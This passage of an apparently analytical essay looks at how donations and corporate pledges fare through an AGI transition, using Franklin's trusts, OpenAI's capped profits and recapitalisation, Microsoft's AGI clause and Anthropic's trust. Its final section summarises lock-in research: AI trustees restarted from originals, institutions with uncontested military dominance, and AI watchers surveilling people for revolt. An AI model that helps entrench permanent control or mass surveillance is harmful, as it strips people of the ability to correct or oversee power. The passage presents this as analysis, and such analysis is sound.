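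People who worry about expropriation sometimes take comfort in the skills, work habits and connections that families keep after losing their property, but most of these would be little use after AGI. Reading ability and hard work raise someone's income because employers pay for them, and employers would stop doing so if AI could do the same work more cheaply. Family connections might stay useful for longer, since knowing an official who decides who gets access to computing power could be valuable even if nobody had a job.

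The families never got their property back. A charitable trust that owned the same land in 1949 would have had nothing in 2010, and no descendants to rebuild its wealth. The closest thing an organisation has to descendants is a group of people who share its aims and stay in touch after it closes. Even the families recovered only partly, since 16% more income is a small advantage compared with six times the land.

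Alesina and colleagues cite similar recoveries elsewhere, including among American slaveholders' families after the Civil War. They also cite research on Florence, where some families have kept their economic status for six centuries and inheritance played a critical part. In Florence, unlike in China, the old families could usually leave property to their heirs.

### Landowners in the Industrial Revolution

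Owners can lose their position without being expropriated. The blogger Beren argues that European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with nearly all the capital and control of the government, and still became a minor force. Beren is mainly concerned with whether humans as a group could stay dominant by owning the capital that AI systems use, but the reasoning also applies to one donor's fund.

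Before industrialisation, capital was mostly farmland, whose yield was predictable. Factories, mines and canals were riskier but could earn far more and grow much faster. Someone who began with a small loan and one factory could overtake a family with thousands of acres. AI could likewise make today's shares and buildings less important than assets that don't exist yet.

Beren thinks the obvious precaution, owning a little of everything, is harder than it sounds, because an index contains established firms and most of the growth goes to new ones. The fastest-growing firms may also need little outside money. For example, a mill owner who could pay for the next mill out of profits had no reason to sell a share of the business to a duke.

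Landlords also struggled to capture industrial profits through rent. They knew what a field would yield and could set a rent that took most of the surplus, but they did not know how much a factory on the same field would earn, so the manufacturer kept most of the gain. Beren adds that investors rarely control the companies they own, because managers know far more about the business.

If newcomers receive even a small part of each round of growth, the original owners' share of total wealth keeps shrinking. The table below shows how that share changes if total wealth doubles ten times, nobody spends any of it, and existing owners receive a fixed part of the growth in each round. Newcomers count as existing owners from the next round onwards.

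| Part of the growth that existing owners capture | Original owners' wealth after ten doublings | Their share of total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 974 times | 95% |
| 90% | 613 times | 60% |
| 50% | 58 times | 6% |

Beren guesses that existing owners captured less than half of the gains, both in the Industrial Revolution and in today's economy. In that case the original owners would be 58 times richer but would have lost 94% of their share. The result is very sensitive to this guess, and Beren gives no measurement to support it.

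American stock market history gives the argument mixed support. Dimson and colleagues report that about 80% of the market's value in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct. Railways alone fell from 63% of the market to less than 1%. Yet railway shares have outperformed the market since 1900. A declining industry can reward its shareholders well if it pays out its profits instead of expanding. Beren's point about capital changing form therefore does not by itself show that owners of the old capital lose.

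The same history is more favorable to index investors than Beren suggests. Technology and healthcare were almost absent from the market in 1900, and a fund that tracked the market would have bought them as they listed. It would have missed their growth as private firms, and its share of the market would have fallen whenever companies issued new shares that it didn't buy. If the fund's holdings grow by 5% a year and new issues raise the whole market's growth to 7%, the fund's share is 43% smaller after 30 years.

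British landowners lost their lead in wealth much more slowly than Beren's account suggests. They owned the coal under their fields and the land that towns needed for housing. In 1761 the Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. Historians of British wealth have generally found that landowners remained the largest group among the very rich until about 1880, roughly a century after the first big cotton mills. Cheap American grain then pushed down farm rents, death duties rose, and many families sold their estates after the First World War.

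A British donor who bought land in 1800 and planned to use the money by 1830 would therefore have had little to fear from industrialisation. This is reassuring only if AI brings change at a similar pace. If a century of technological progress happens in a few years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, a decline like the landowners' might run its full course before a donor spends the money.

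Some aristocratic families have stayed rich. The Grosvenors, headed by the Duke of Westminster, still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia, which were fields before London spread over them. Readers of Beren's essay have objected that many aristocrats' heirs are still rich, but families that kept their money are easier to notice than those that lost it. England and Scotland had only 322 peers in 1707, while a much larger number of families lived on rents, and few of their descendants do so now. In France, Russia and China, revolutions took most of the old estates.

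The surviving fortunes are also weak evidence that their owners kept their influence. In 1800 the great landowners sat in the House of Lords, controlled many seats in the Commons and could block any law. The Lords lost their veto over most legislation in 1911, when many peers were still very wealthy. Their heirs may live more comfortably than any eighteenth-century duke, but they no longer control national policy.

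### Franklin's 200-year trusts

The best-documented case of patient philanthropy began when Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Under his instructions, reprinted in full in *The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923), the cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. Each could borrow £15 to £60 and would repay a tenth of the principal every year. Franklin had started his own printing business with loans from two friends and wanted to help others in the same way.

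Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and go on lending the other £31,000, which would grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century. The city and the state would divide this as they liked, as Franklin did not presume "to carry my Views farther".

Both funds survived for the full 200 years, but neither came close to his forecast:

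| | Forecast for each city, in dollars | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first century | $638,000 | $391,000 (1891) | $172,000 (1907) |
| End of the second century | $19.8 million | $4.5 million | $2 million |

The forecasts use Vierling's exchange rate. The first Boston figure comes from Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*, and the first Philadelphia figure from *The Last Page*. The final sums come from *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990).

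Franklin assumed an interest rate that was only slightly too high. Vierling calculated that the Boston fund earned 4.46% a year in its first century instead of 5%, which left it with 40% less than Franklin expected. Inflation took away most of the remaining apparent gain. A historian told Butterfield that £2,000 in 1790 might have bought as much as $1 million in 1990. On that rough estimate, the two funds together ended with six or seven times their original purchasing power, in addition to what they had paid out at the halfway point.

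The loans failed long before the funds did. As factories replaced workshops, fewer young men served apprenticeships or set up on their own, and Boston's managers began to accept applicants who were simply mechanics. *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, records that less than 6% of the money was on loan by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866. The last loan was in 1886. The managers put most of the fund into an insurance company instead and left it there for about a century.

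Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, blames the managers in both cities, who he thinks undervalued Franklin's idea of helping industrious citizens become independent. The managers could probably have done more, but only by changing Franklin's terms. Franklin had described his borrowers so precisely that, within two generations, an economic transition left few people who fit the description.

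When the first payout came due, people fought over it. Boston's authorities had decided in 1882 to use the money to pay off the debt on a park. Franklin's heirs sued and lost. The managers then chose to build a trade school, and the city treasurer challenged their right to spend anything. In 1904 the state's highest court removed the aldermen from the board and appointed new managers. Andrew Carnegie matched the fund, and a technical school opened in 1908, 17 years after the centenary. This was a good use and close to Franklin's purpose. But a fund that took 17 years to start spending would be too late for almost every decision in a fast transition.

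The legal restrictions did work as a commitment device against one attempt to end the trust early, which almost everyone with an interest in the money supported. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature passed an act to give the whole Boston fund, then worth about $1.6 million, to the technical school. Boston's council and mayor agreed to the city's part, and the managers also wanted it. The court refused, holding that Franklin had meant to make gifts to later generations as well as lend to craftsmen, and that the aim of making gifts was still achievable even though the aim of lending was not.

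The terms of Franklin's bequest still loosened later. According to Mental Floss, more than 7,000 medical students received loans from the Boston fund between 1960 and 1990. In Philadelphia, officials proposed to mark the 200th anniversary by spending some of the money on a concert featuring Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a committee recommended grants for school leavers who wanted to learn a trade, which was much closer to the original plan. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* reports that the museum received $850,000 from the bequest after the 200 years ended.

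By then the sums were too small to change much. Massachusetts was entitled to 74% of the Boston fund, or about $3.3 million. Butterfield put the state's budget deficit that year at $1 billion, so the money would have covered 0.3% of it.

Cautious investment did more damage to the funds than any government. After the payout in 1894, about $102,000 remained in Boston, and it grew by roughly 4% a year until 1990. At close to the return on American shares since 1900, it would have grown to several hundred million dollars. BenefitsPRO's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017) compares the Boston fund with the Schoellkopf Fund, a private charitable fund with few limits on its investments. The Schoellkopf Fund grew by 285% in the 1950s, while the Boston fund grew by 75%. One decade of rising share prices is weak evidence for private management in general, and investors in 1894 could not have known that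 American shares would do so well. But the comparison shows how far a fund can fall behind others while its trustees avoid every obvious risk.

### Endowments that governments took

Franklin chose purposes that the authorities liked, and the same authorities would receive the money. Other founders were less fortunate. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 English monasteries and similar houses and took their property. In 1547 Parliament abolished the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for a founder's soul. Founders had meant them to last until the end of the world, and some had operated for more than 200 years. The colleges of Oxford and Cambridge also owned a lot of land, but they were allowed to keep it.

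The Crown wanted the money in each case, but it spared institutions that the new religious regime could use. A donor who funds hospitals somewhat resembles the founder of a college. One who funds lawsuits over how a future government treats AI systems may be closer to the founder of a chantry.

Poor management is a less dramatic danger. *Current Developments in Municipal Law* (Massachusetts Division of Local Services, 2011) opens with a case in which a girls' school sued the city of Quincy over its duties as trustee of two old Adams family funds. The school could sue because it was a beneficiary with lawyers and a financial reason to complain. Beneficiaries who don't exist yet, such as future people and AI systems, can't sue trustees who neglect them.

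These examples show how endowments fail, but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need a list of all the endowments founded in, say, 1800, including those that left no records. Famous cases are a poor substitute because some, like Franklin's trusts, are famous partly for lasting so long.

### From the record to hazard rates

Hazard rates make it easier to compare such different records. The rates below assume that the danger was constant over the period:

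| Record | What counts as a loss | Chance over the period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic shares, American data | Less purchasing power after 30 years | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| Foreign shares, 38 developed countries | Less purchasing power after 30 years | 4.1% | 0.14% |
| Domestic shares, 39 developed countries | Less purchasing power after 30 years | 12.1% | 0.43% |
| Franklin's trusts | Loss of the whole fund in 200 years | None of 2 | Below about 0.75% |
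| Countries whose exchanges closed in or after the Second World War | Communist takeover between 1939 and 1948 | 4 of 15 | 3.1% |

The share figures are not strictly hazard rates, because most investors who lost money did not lose everything. For the trusts, 400 fund-years without a total loss would be unlikely if the annual rate were above about 0.75%, but the uncertainty is larger than this suggests because the two trusts are not a random sample. The last row counts Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania. Global Financial Data lists only countries whose exchanges closed, so adding Sweden, Switzerland or the United States would lower that row's rate.

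For a donor in a stable country, 1% a year is a reasonable and fairly cautious estimate of the risk of losing legal title in normal times. At that rate, a fund has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years. If the transition is turbulent and the rate rises to 10%, the fund has a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

A donor who relied on an average annual risk of failure would overestimate the risk before the transition and underestimate it during the transition. Suppose a fund faces a 1% annual risk for 20 calm years, then a 10% annual risk for ten turbulent years. Its chance of surviving all 30 years is 29%, the same as if the risk had been about 4.1% every year. But the constant rate would put its chance of reaching year 20 at 43% instead of 82%, and its chance of then surviving the last ten years at 66% instead of 35%.

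Losses in a crisis also tend to happen together. An English family that split its money among ten chantries in ten counties in 1530 would have lost all of them to the same act of Parliament. Dividing a donation among ten foundations in one country protects against a dishonest trustee but not against a new law. The record of foreign shares suggests that spreading assets between countries works better, unless the crisis affects every country at once, which AI might well do.

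Recent success can make any of these rates look too low. Goetzmann describes 11 stock markets in developing countries that returned 23.7% a year after foreign investors began to count them as open to investment, but only 1.3% a year before. Someone who judged them by the recent data would have missed the long failure that came first. Anyone who studies American shares and large foundations only since 1945 may take false comfort in the same way.

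The past could also make the transition look more dangerous than it will be. Many seizures happened when governments were poor, at war or committed to abolishing private property. A government that AI had made much richer might have less need of other people's money, but it would also have less reason to hold back once it no longer needed workers. We can't tell from history which effect would be stronger, so a figure of 10% a year is a judgement about AI. It is about three times the rate of communist takeover in the last row of the table, which comes from some of the countries that the Second World War hit hardest.

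## The record of AI companies' pledges about the world after AGI

Several AI companies have made promises about the period after AGI is built, when somebody will have to decide who profits from it and who controls it. That period may be much closer than the one Franklin planned for, when he had to guess what Boston would need two centuries after his death. Investors, regulators and the companies themselves have already put some of these promises under pressure. For a donor today, the record of these promises is in some ways better evidence than the history of monasteries or railway shares, although all the pressure so far has come before AGI.

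### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Investors in that arm accepted a cap on their returns, which *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* puts at 100 times the original stake. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap would hardly have mattered if OpenAI had become an ordinary successful company, but if AGI made it worth many trillions of dollars, most of that money would belong to the nonprofit, which had a duty to benefit humanity.

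In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would run charitable projects in health care, education and science but no longer control the business. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the company said it needed the change because it had to raise more capital than it had imagined, and investors providing such large sums wanted conventional shares. By May 2025 it was clear that OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' returns.

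They ended with the recapitalisation of 28 October 2025, in which everyone exchanged their old claims for ordinary shares. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that threshold. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers.

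The 15 years end in October 2040, and the share price would have to rise about 16.6% a year to reach the threshold by then. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, people could settle many of the questions it raises before the warrant pays anything.

### What the nonprofit gave up

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original proposal, compares the nonprofit's stake under three arrangements. When investors' profits were capped, the nonprofit held about 2% of the equity, according to 2023 reports, and was entitled to all profits above the caps. In early 2025, the press valued its stake under the December 2024 proposal at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. The final deal gave it 26%.

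OpenAI has not published the details of its caps, so any comparison needs an assumption about them. The assumption in the table is that owners would have shared the first $1 trillion of value, with 2% going to the nonprofit, and that the nonprofit would have received everything beyond that. The table leaves out taxes, later share issues and the warrant.

| Regime | Nonprofit's stake if OpenAI is worth $500 billion | If OpenAI is worth $20 trillion |
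|---|---|---|
| Profit caps, 2019 to 2025 | $10 billion | $19 trillion |
| Proposal of December 2024 | $45 billion to $95 billion | $1.8 trillion to $3.8 trillion |
| Recapitalisation of October 2025 | $130 billion | $5.2 trillion |

On these assumptions, the foundation is better off under the new deal as long as OpenAI is worth less than about $1.3 trillion. At $20 trillion, its stake is worth little more than a quarter of what it would have received under the caps. A higher cap narrows the gap, but if the other owners had received the first $5 trillion, the foundation would still have received about $15 trillion, nearly three times the value of its 26% stake.

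The warrant could make up some of the difference. Suppose it covers new shares equal to a tenth of the existing ones, at ten times their October 2025 price. If OpenAI were worth $20 trillion, the foundation's total would rise from $5.2 trillion to about $6.2 trillion. Even a much larger warrant at that price could not restore the old terms. The foundation would have to pay the set price for each new share, so the other owners would keep at least $3.7 trillion, compared with about $1 trillion under the caps.

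Ignoring the warrant, if OpenAI will be worth either $500 billion or $20 trillion, the caps are worth more to the nonprofit on average once the chance of the higher value exceeds 0.9%.

OpenAI argues in its defence that a company with capped returns might never have raised enough money to become so valuable. That is reasonable, but for the nonprofit to break even, the recapitalisation would have to make a $20 trillion OpenAI three or four times as likely, unless that outcome was very unlikely to begin with. OpenAI had raised money at a $157 billion valuation in October 2024 with the caps in place, although those investors may have expected the caps to be removed.

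thezvi estimates that the deal moved hundreds of billions of dollars from the nonprofit to investors and calls it potentially the largest theft in human history, though he allows that the break-up of the Soviet Union may have involved a larger one. His estimate depends on how likely the enormous valuations were, and on whether anyone would have honoured the caps when they began to cost investors trillions. The nonprofit may have exchanged a huge but fragile claim for a smaller one that courts and investors understand. For a donor who wants influence after AGI it is still a bad precedent, because the caps promised the most money in exactly the future where the donor would need it.

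### What the attorneys general obtained

A state's attorney general supervises its charities, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. The two attorneys general agreed in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain considers a substantial improvement on the December proposal. Company directors must put the mission before shareholders' interests on questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the foundation's rights, and the attorneys general can hire experts to examine it at the company's expense.

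OpenAI stresses that the foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. This power is weaker in practice because seven of the foundation's eight directors also joined the company's board at the closing, so the foundation's board would mostly be judging its own members. OpenAI promised that within a year one more director would serve only on the foundation's board, which would still leave six on both.

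Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They own 74% of the company, so they could do this without the foundation if the holders of about nine-tenths of their shares agreed.

The attorneys general also dealt with a promise that predated the caps. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The December proposal did not mention this promise. The attorneys general insisted that the new company adopt the whole charter as its principles for carrying out its mission, and it did. A Delaware official called this a key concession.

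However, OpenAI did not put the promise into its certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain says it would need to do to make the promise legally binding. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, shared its values and was close enough to AGI. A company that didn't want to stop could dispute any of these points until the race was over.

### Musk's lawsuit

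Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued it over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts his claim at $150 billion. In May 2026 an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind the judge, found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him, and an appeal would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could.

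The case is weak evidence about whether courts would enforce a founding mission, but it shows a practical problem with promises about AGI. A company can depart from such a promise years before AGI arrives, and the time limit for a lawsuit may start when the donor learns of the departure, or should have. A donor who waits to see whether the promise matters may therefore be too late to sue.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

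When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. Under the resulting terms, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces these terms until they disappeared. OpenAI had also said that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Not For Private Gain observes that this left open the possibility of not selling AGI at all if that was better for humanity.

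For the clause to work, the companies had to agree on what AGI was. The charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which would be hard to prove in court. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This financial test was easier to measure but had little to do with the charter's definition, since a company could earn that much from a popular product that still needed people for most work.

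The terms changed again at the recapitalisation. Under the agreement Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but much less depended on the result. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

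In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total limit, and that its licence would last through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. That is clearly right for the payments and the rights to models and products. But Microsoft's announcement didn't mention the research methods, so part of the old clause could survive in the unpublished contract.

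Only Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree to these changes, and both gained. Microsoft no longer risked losing its rights because of a disputed scientific judgement, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. The public would have benefited most from keeping AGI out of commercial hands, but it was not a party to the contract.

The companies ended up using dates instead of a definition of AGI. Trustees could also choose a fixed date, such as 2032, because nobody could dispute whether it had arrived. But a fund that opens on a fixed date may open before or after the decisions it was created for.

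### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more general promise in 2020. Under a Windfall Clause, a company would sign a binding commitment to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. The idea was that companies would agree while such profits were unlikely and the promise therefore cost them little. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated it with a schedule that works like income tax brackets. The last column applies it to a world economy of $100 trillion:

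| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away | Payment from this band if profit is $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $800 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

A company with $5 trillion in profit would pay $809 billion, or 16%. A company with $200 billion in profit, which is very large by today's standards, would pay $1 billion.

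Investors keep at least half of every additional dollar under the clause, so it takes less from them than OpenAI's caps did. It would also be easier to extend to many companies, because it doesn't depend on what each investor paid. But it applies to profits, which a company could keep low by buying more chips or moving earnings to an affiliate. O'Keefe and colleagues knew that evasion would be a problem, and a good contract could prevent some of it. It would be harder to find a court able to collect $809 billion from a company whose AI systems a government relied on.

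No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. This is discouraging, because the promise should be easiest to obtain before anyone knows which company will win. A company may fear that if it signs alone, investors will prefer its rivals, as OpenAI said they did when its returns were capped. The promise is also becoming less hypothetical as AI companies' profits grow, so the period when it is easy to sign may be ending.

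### Anthropic's trust after the share listing

Anthropic promised influence over its board instead of money. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who could balance investors' interests against the public's when its decisions had consequences far beyond the company.

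Critics doubted from the beginning that the trust could resist the investors whose influence it was supposed to balance. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that under the early rules, a large enough majority of stockholders, including those investors, could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company and groups of long-standing stockholders also had the right to enforce the trust agreement.

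The trust did gain the right to elect a majority of the board, but for a time the directors it had chosen were not a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the trust could fill four of the seven board seats in early October 2026, but it had left one empty since a director resigned in May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three who were not, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have regained their majority by filling the empty seat. The trust agreement was still unpublished at that time, so outsiders couldn't check how investors might amend it.

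Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before the sale, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' special share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust still elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs additional approval. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they decide the other three. Public shareholders have a claim on profits but can't outvote either group.

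The trust therefore survived the listing. Anthropic was in a strong enough position to sell about $81 billion of stock with the trust in place, whereas OpenAI had told the public that investors required a conventional structure. The comparison is not exact, because the trust limits investors' control but not their profits. Investors who expect a company to do well may readily give up votes but object to a limit on what they can earn.

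Sources still disagree about how much power the trust has. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that it can stop company decisions, while *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Both could be right if the trustees act through the directors they choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) confirms that employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that votes on limited matters.

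On that reading, the trust protects Anthropic's mission better against outside investors than against the founders. This may change, because the founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

Its purpose could drift before then. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The four trustees at the time of the listing were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with this experience may be very good at keeping a company honest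 but have less to offer on questions such as whether to build the next model at all.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares in the company to charity, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the combined pledge was worth about $112 billion at the offer price of $83.

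The founders' special share makes the pledge easier to keep. Founders usually lose votes when they give stock away, which gives them a reason to delay. Anthropic's founders could each give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. This is good for the charities, but it means the pledge does little to spread power more widely.

Like the Giving Pledge, the promise by Anthropic's founders is probably unenforceable unless a founder has signed a binding agreement with a particular charity. A rising share price would make it more tempting to delay or back out. The company has already put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. This transfer is more secure than a pledge, but Anthropic owns the fund, and its value to the public depends on who decides how to spend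 it.

### Who could enforce the promises, and who could change them

The table compares the promises on the two points that seem to have mattered most:

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Who could change it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit caps | The nonprofit and the attorneys general | OpenAI, if the attorneys general did not object | Gone since October 2025 |
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise | The attorneys general, but only weakly | OpenAI, under their supervision | Never visibly triggered |
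| AGI terms with Microsoft | The two companies | The two companies | Gone, except perhaps for research methods |
| Windfall Clause | Whoever the contract named | The parties to it | No known signatory |
| Anthropic's trust | The company and long-standing stockholders, under the early rules | A large majority of stockholders, under the early rules | In force, alongside the founders' share |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Probably nobody | Each founder | Too early to judge |

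Promises changed most easily when everyone who had to consent could gain from the change. Microsoft and OpenAI could offer each other better terms. The attorneys general were harder to satisfy because they had no shares in OpenAI. They secured lasting rights that the December proposal would have taken from the nonprofit, but they negotiated over the caps instead of insisting on them. The court that refused to end Franklin's Boston trust early could point to his clear intentions, whereas OpenAI's caps were terms of investment that nobody had made irrevocable.

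The caps on investors' returns cost them nothing while OpenAI was worth little. They became a serious burden only when investors could imagine the company being worth trillions, and by then OpenAI needed much more of their money. Pressure to abandon a similar promise is likely to be strongest shortly before the promise starts to matter, when the people who would pay can see how much they stand to lose.

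OpenAI's caps and the Microsoft clause each lasted between six and seven years. The stop-and-assist promise is more than eight years old, if one counts it as intact, and Anthropic's trust is more than three. That makes two failures in a combined 25 years or so, or very roughly 8% a year. At that rate, a promise has a little under an even chance of lasting ten years, compared with about 90% for a fund facing the 1% annual risk suggested earlier for legal title in normal times. Four famous promises from two companies can't support a precise estimate, and promises that fail get more press coverage. Still, the difference is large enough that a donor should not treat a company's pledge as property.

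It is unclear whether AGI would make such promises more or less secure. A company with AI systems that could do all its work might no longer need outside capital, so investors could not force it to drop a promise as they did with the caps. It would also depend less on the employees, customers and regulators whose trust now gives it a reason to keep its word. Promises to AI systems are similarly weak today, because the systems can't sue a company that breaks them.

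## Commitments enforced by AI or made to AI: theory and experiments

Franklin's managers and OpenAI's investors could reinterpret or renegotiate old promises because people ran every organisation involved, and people change their minds. An AI system built to uphold one set of terms might be much harder to persuade. If such systems become available during the transition, a donor could use one to leave instructions more durable than any earlier deed. Companies might also make promises to AI systems in exchange for their cooperation.

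### How an institution could keep its purpose

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that once AGI exists, people could build institutions able to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that such institutions would be feasible, and leave open whether anyone would want them. They define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

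The founders would first have to preserve the goal. Written instructions last well but often fail to cover new cases, as Boston's managers found when they ran out of the craftsmen Franklin had described. The founders could instead store a complete AI system that understands the goal, or a digital copy of a human mind, and let their successors ask it about each new case. Its keepers could copy either one exactly and repair damage by comparing the copies. If each copy of a digit has a 0.1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong for about three digits in a million. With five copies, the majority will be wrong for about one digit in 100 million. Keeping copies on several continents would also protect against local disasters.

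The institution would then need staff who stay loyal. AI staff would not retire or die, but they would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals. Finnveden et al. suggest restarting them often from the original version, asking fresh copies of it to judge important decisions, and letting several copies vote.

Voting works well only against independent errors. If five AI trustees each have a 10% chance of misreading a deed, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five are copies of one system and are always misled by the same arguments, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such arguments, and in the extreme case halt philosophy or even technological progress. That might preserve the goal, but it would be a bad way to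 run a fund for deciding how to treat AI systems, since the donor would presumably want the trustees to learn which of those systems have interests that count.

Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that it has uncontested military and economic dominance. AI systems would do all its essential work, so a strike could not bring it down. They could also watch everyone for signs of revolt. A tyranny could use these methods as easily as a democracy could. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for one AI watcher running around the clock. The price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same watcher might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year.

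The three co-authors consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about loyalty, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Holden Karnofsky is more cautious. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-run future.

A donor who wants a fund to last 20 years needs far less than this. The donor might be able to buy faithful storage and loyal staff, which would protect the fund's purpose. Protecting its title to its assets would take military dominance, which no donor can buy, so a fund with perfectly loyal AI trustees would depend on courts and governments as much as any other fund.

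### Stability that builds on itself

MacAskill thinks lasting control could begin without a single dominant power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he suggests that one country could use AI to enforce a constitution within its borders, or that two countries could build AI to enforce a treaty.

The arrangement also would not have to be secure from the start. A government that expects to last ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of getting through five of them, 310 years in all, is 59%. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance of never failing is about 81%.

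Timing would then matter a great deal to a fund. MacAskill points out that if star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever receives them first could hold them indefinitely, and that at an auction the richest bidders would get the most. A fund that held a large share of wealth at the time of the auction could buy permanent influence, but if its trustees acted a year late, there might be nothing left to buy.

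MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be. That would leave a lot for a patient fund to influence later. His estimate is a personal judgement about the future as a whole, so it is weak evidence about any particular decision.

### AI trustees and treaty enforcers

Trammell and Patel mention AI as a possible commitment device, alongside stricter family trusts, because it may be much easier to commit an AI agent to a policy than to commit a person to one. An AI trustee that could not be bribed or flattered would also be valuable to a charity.

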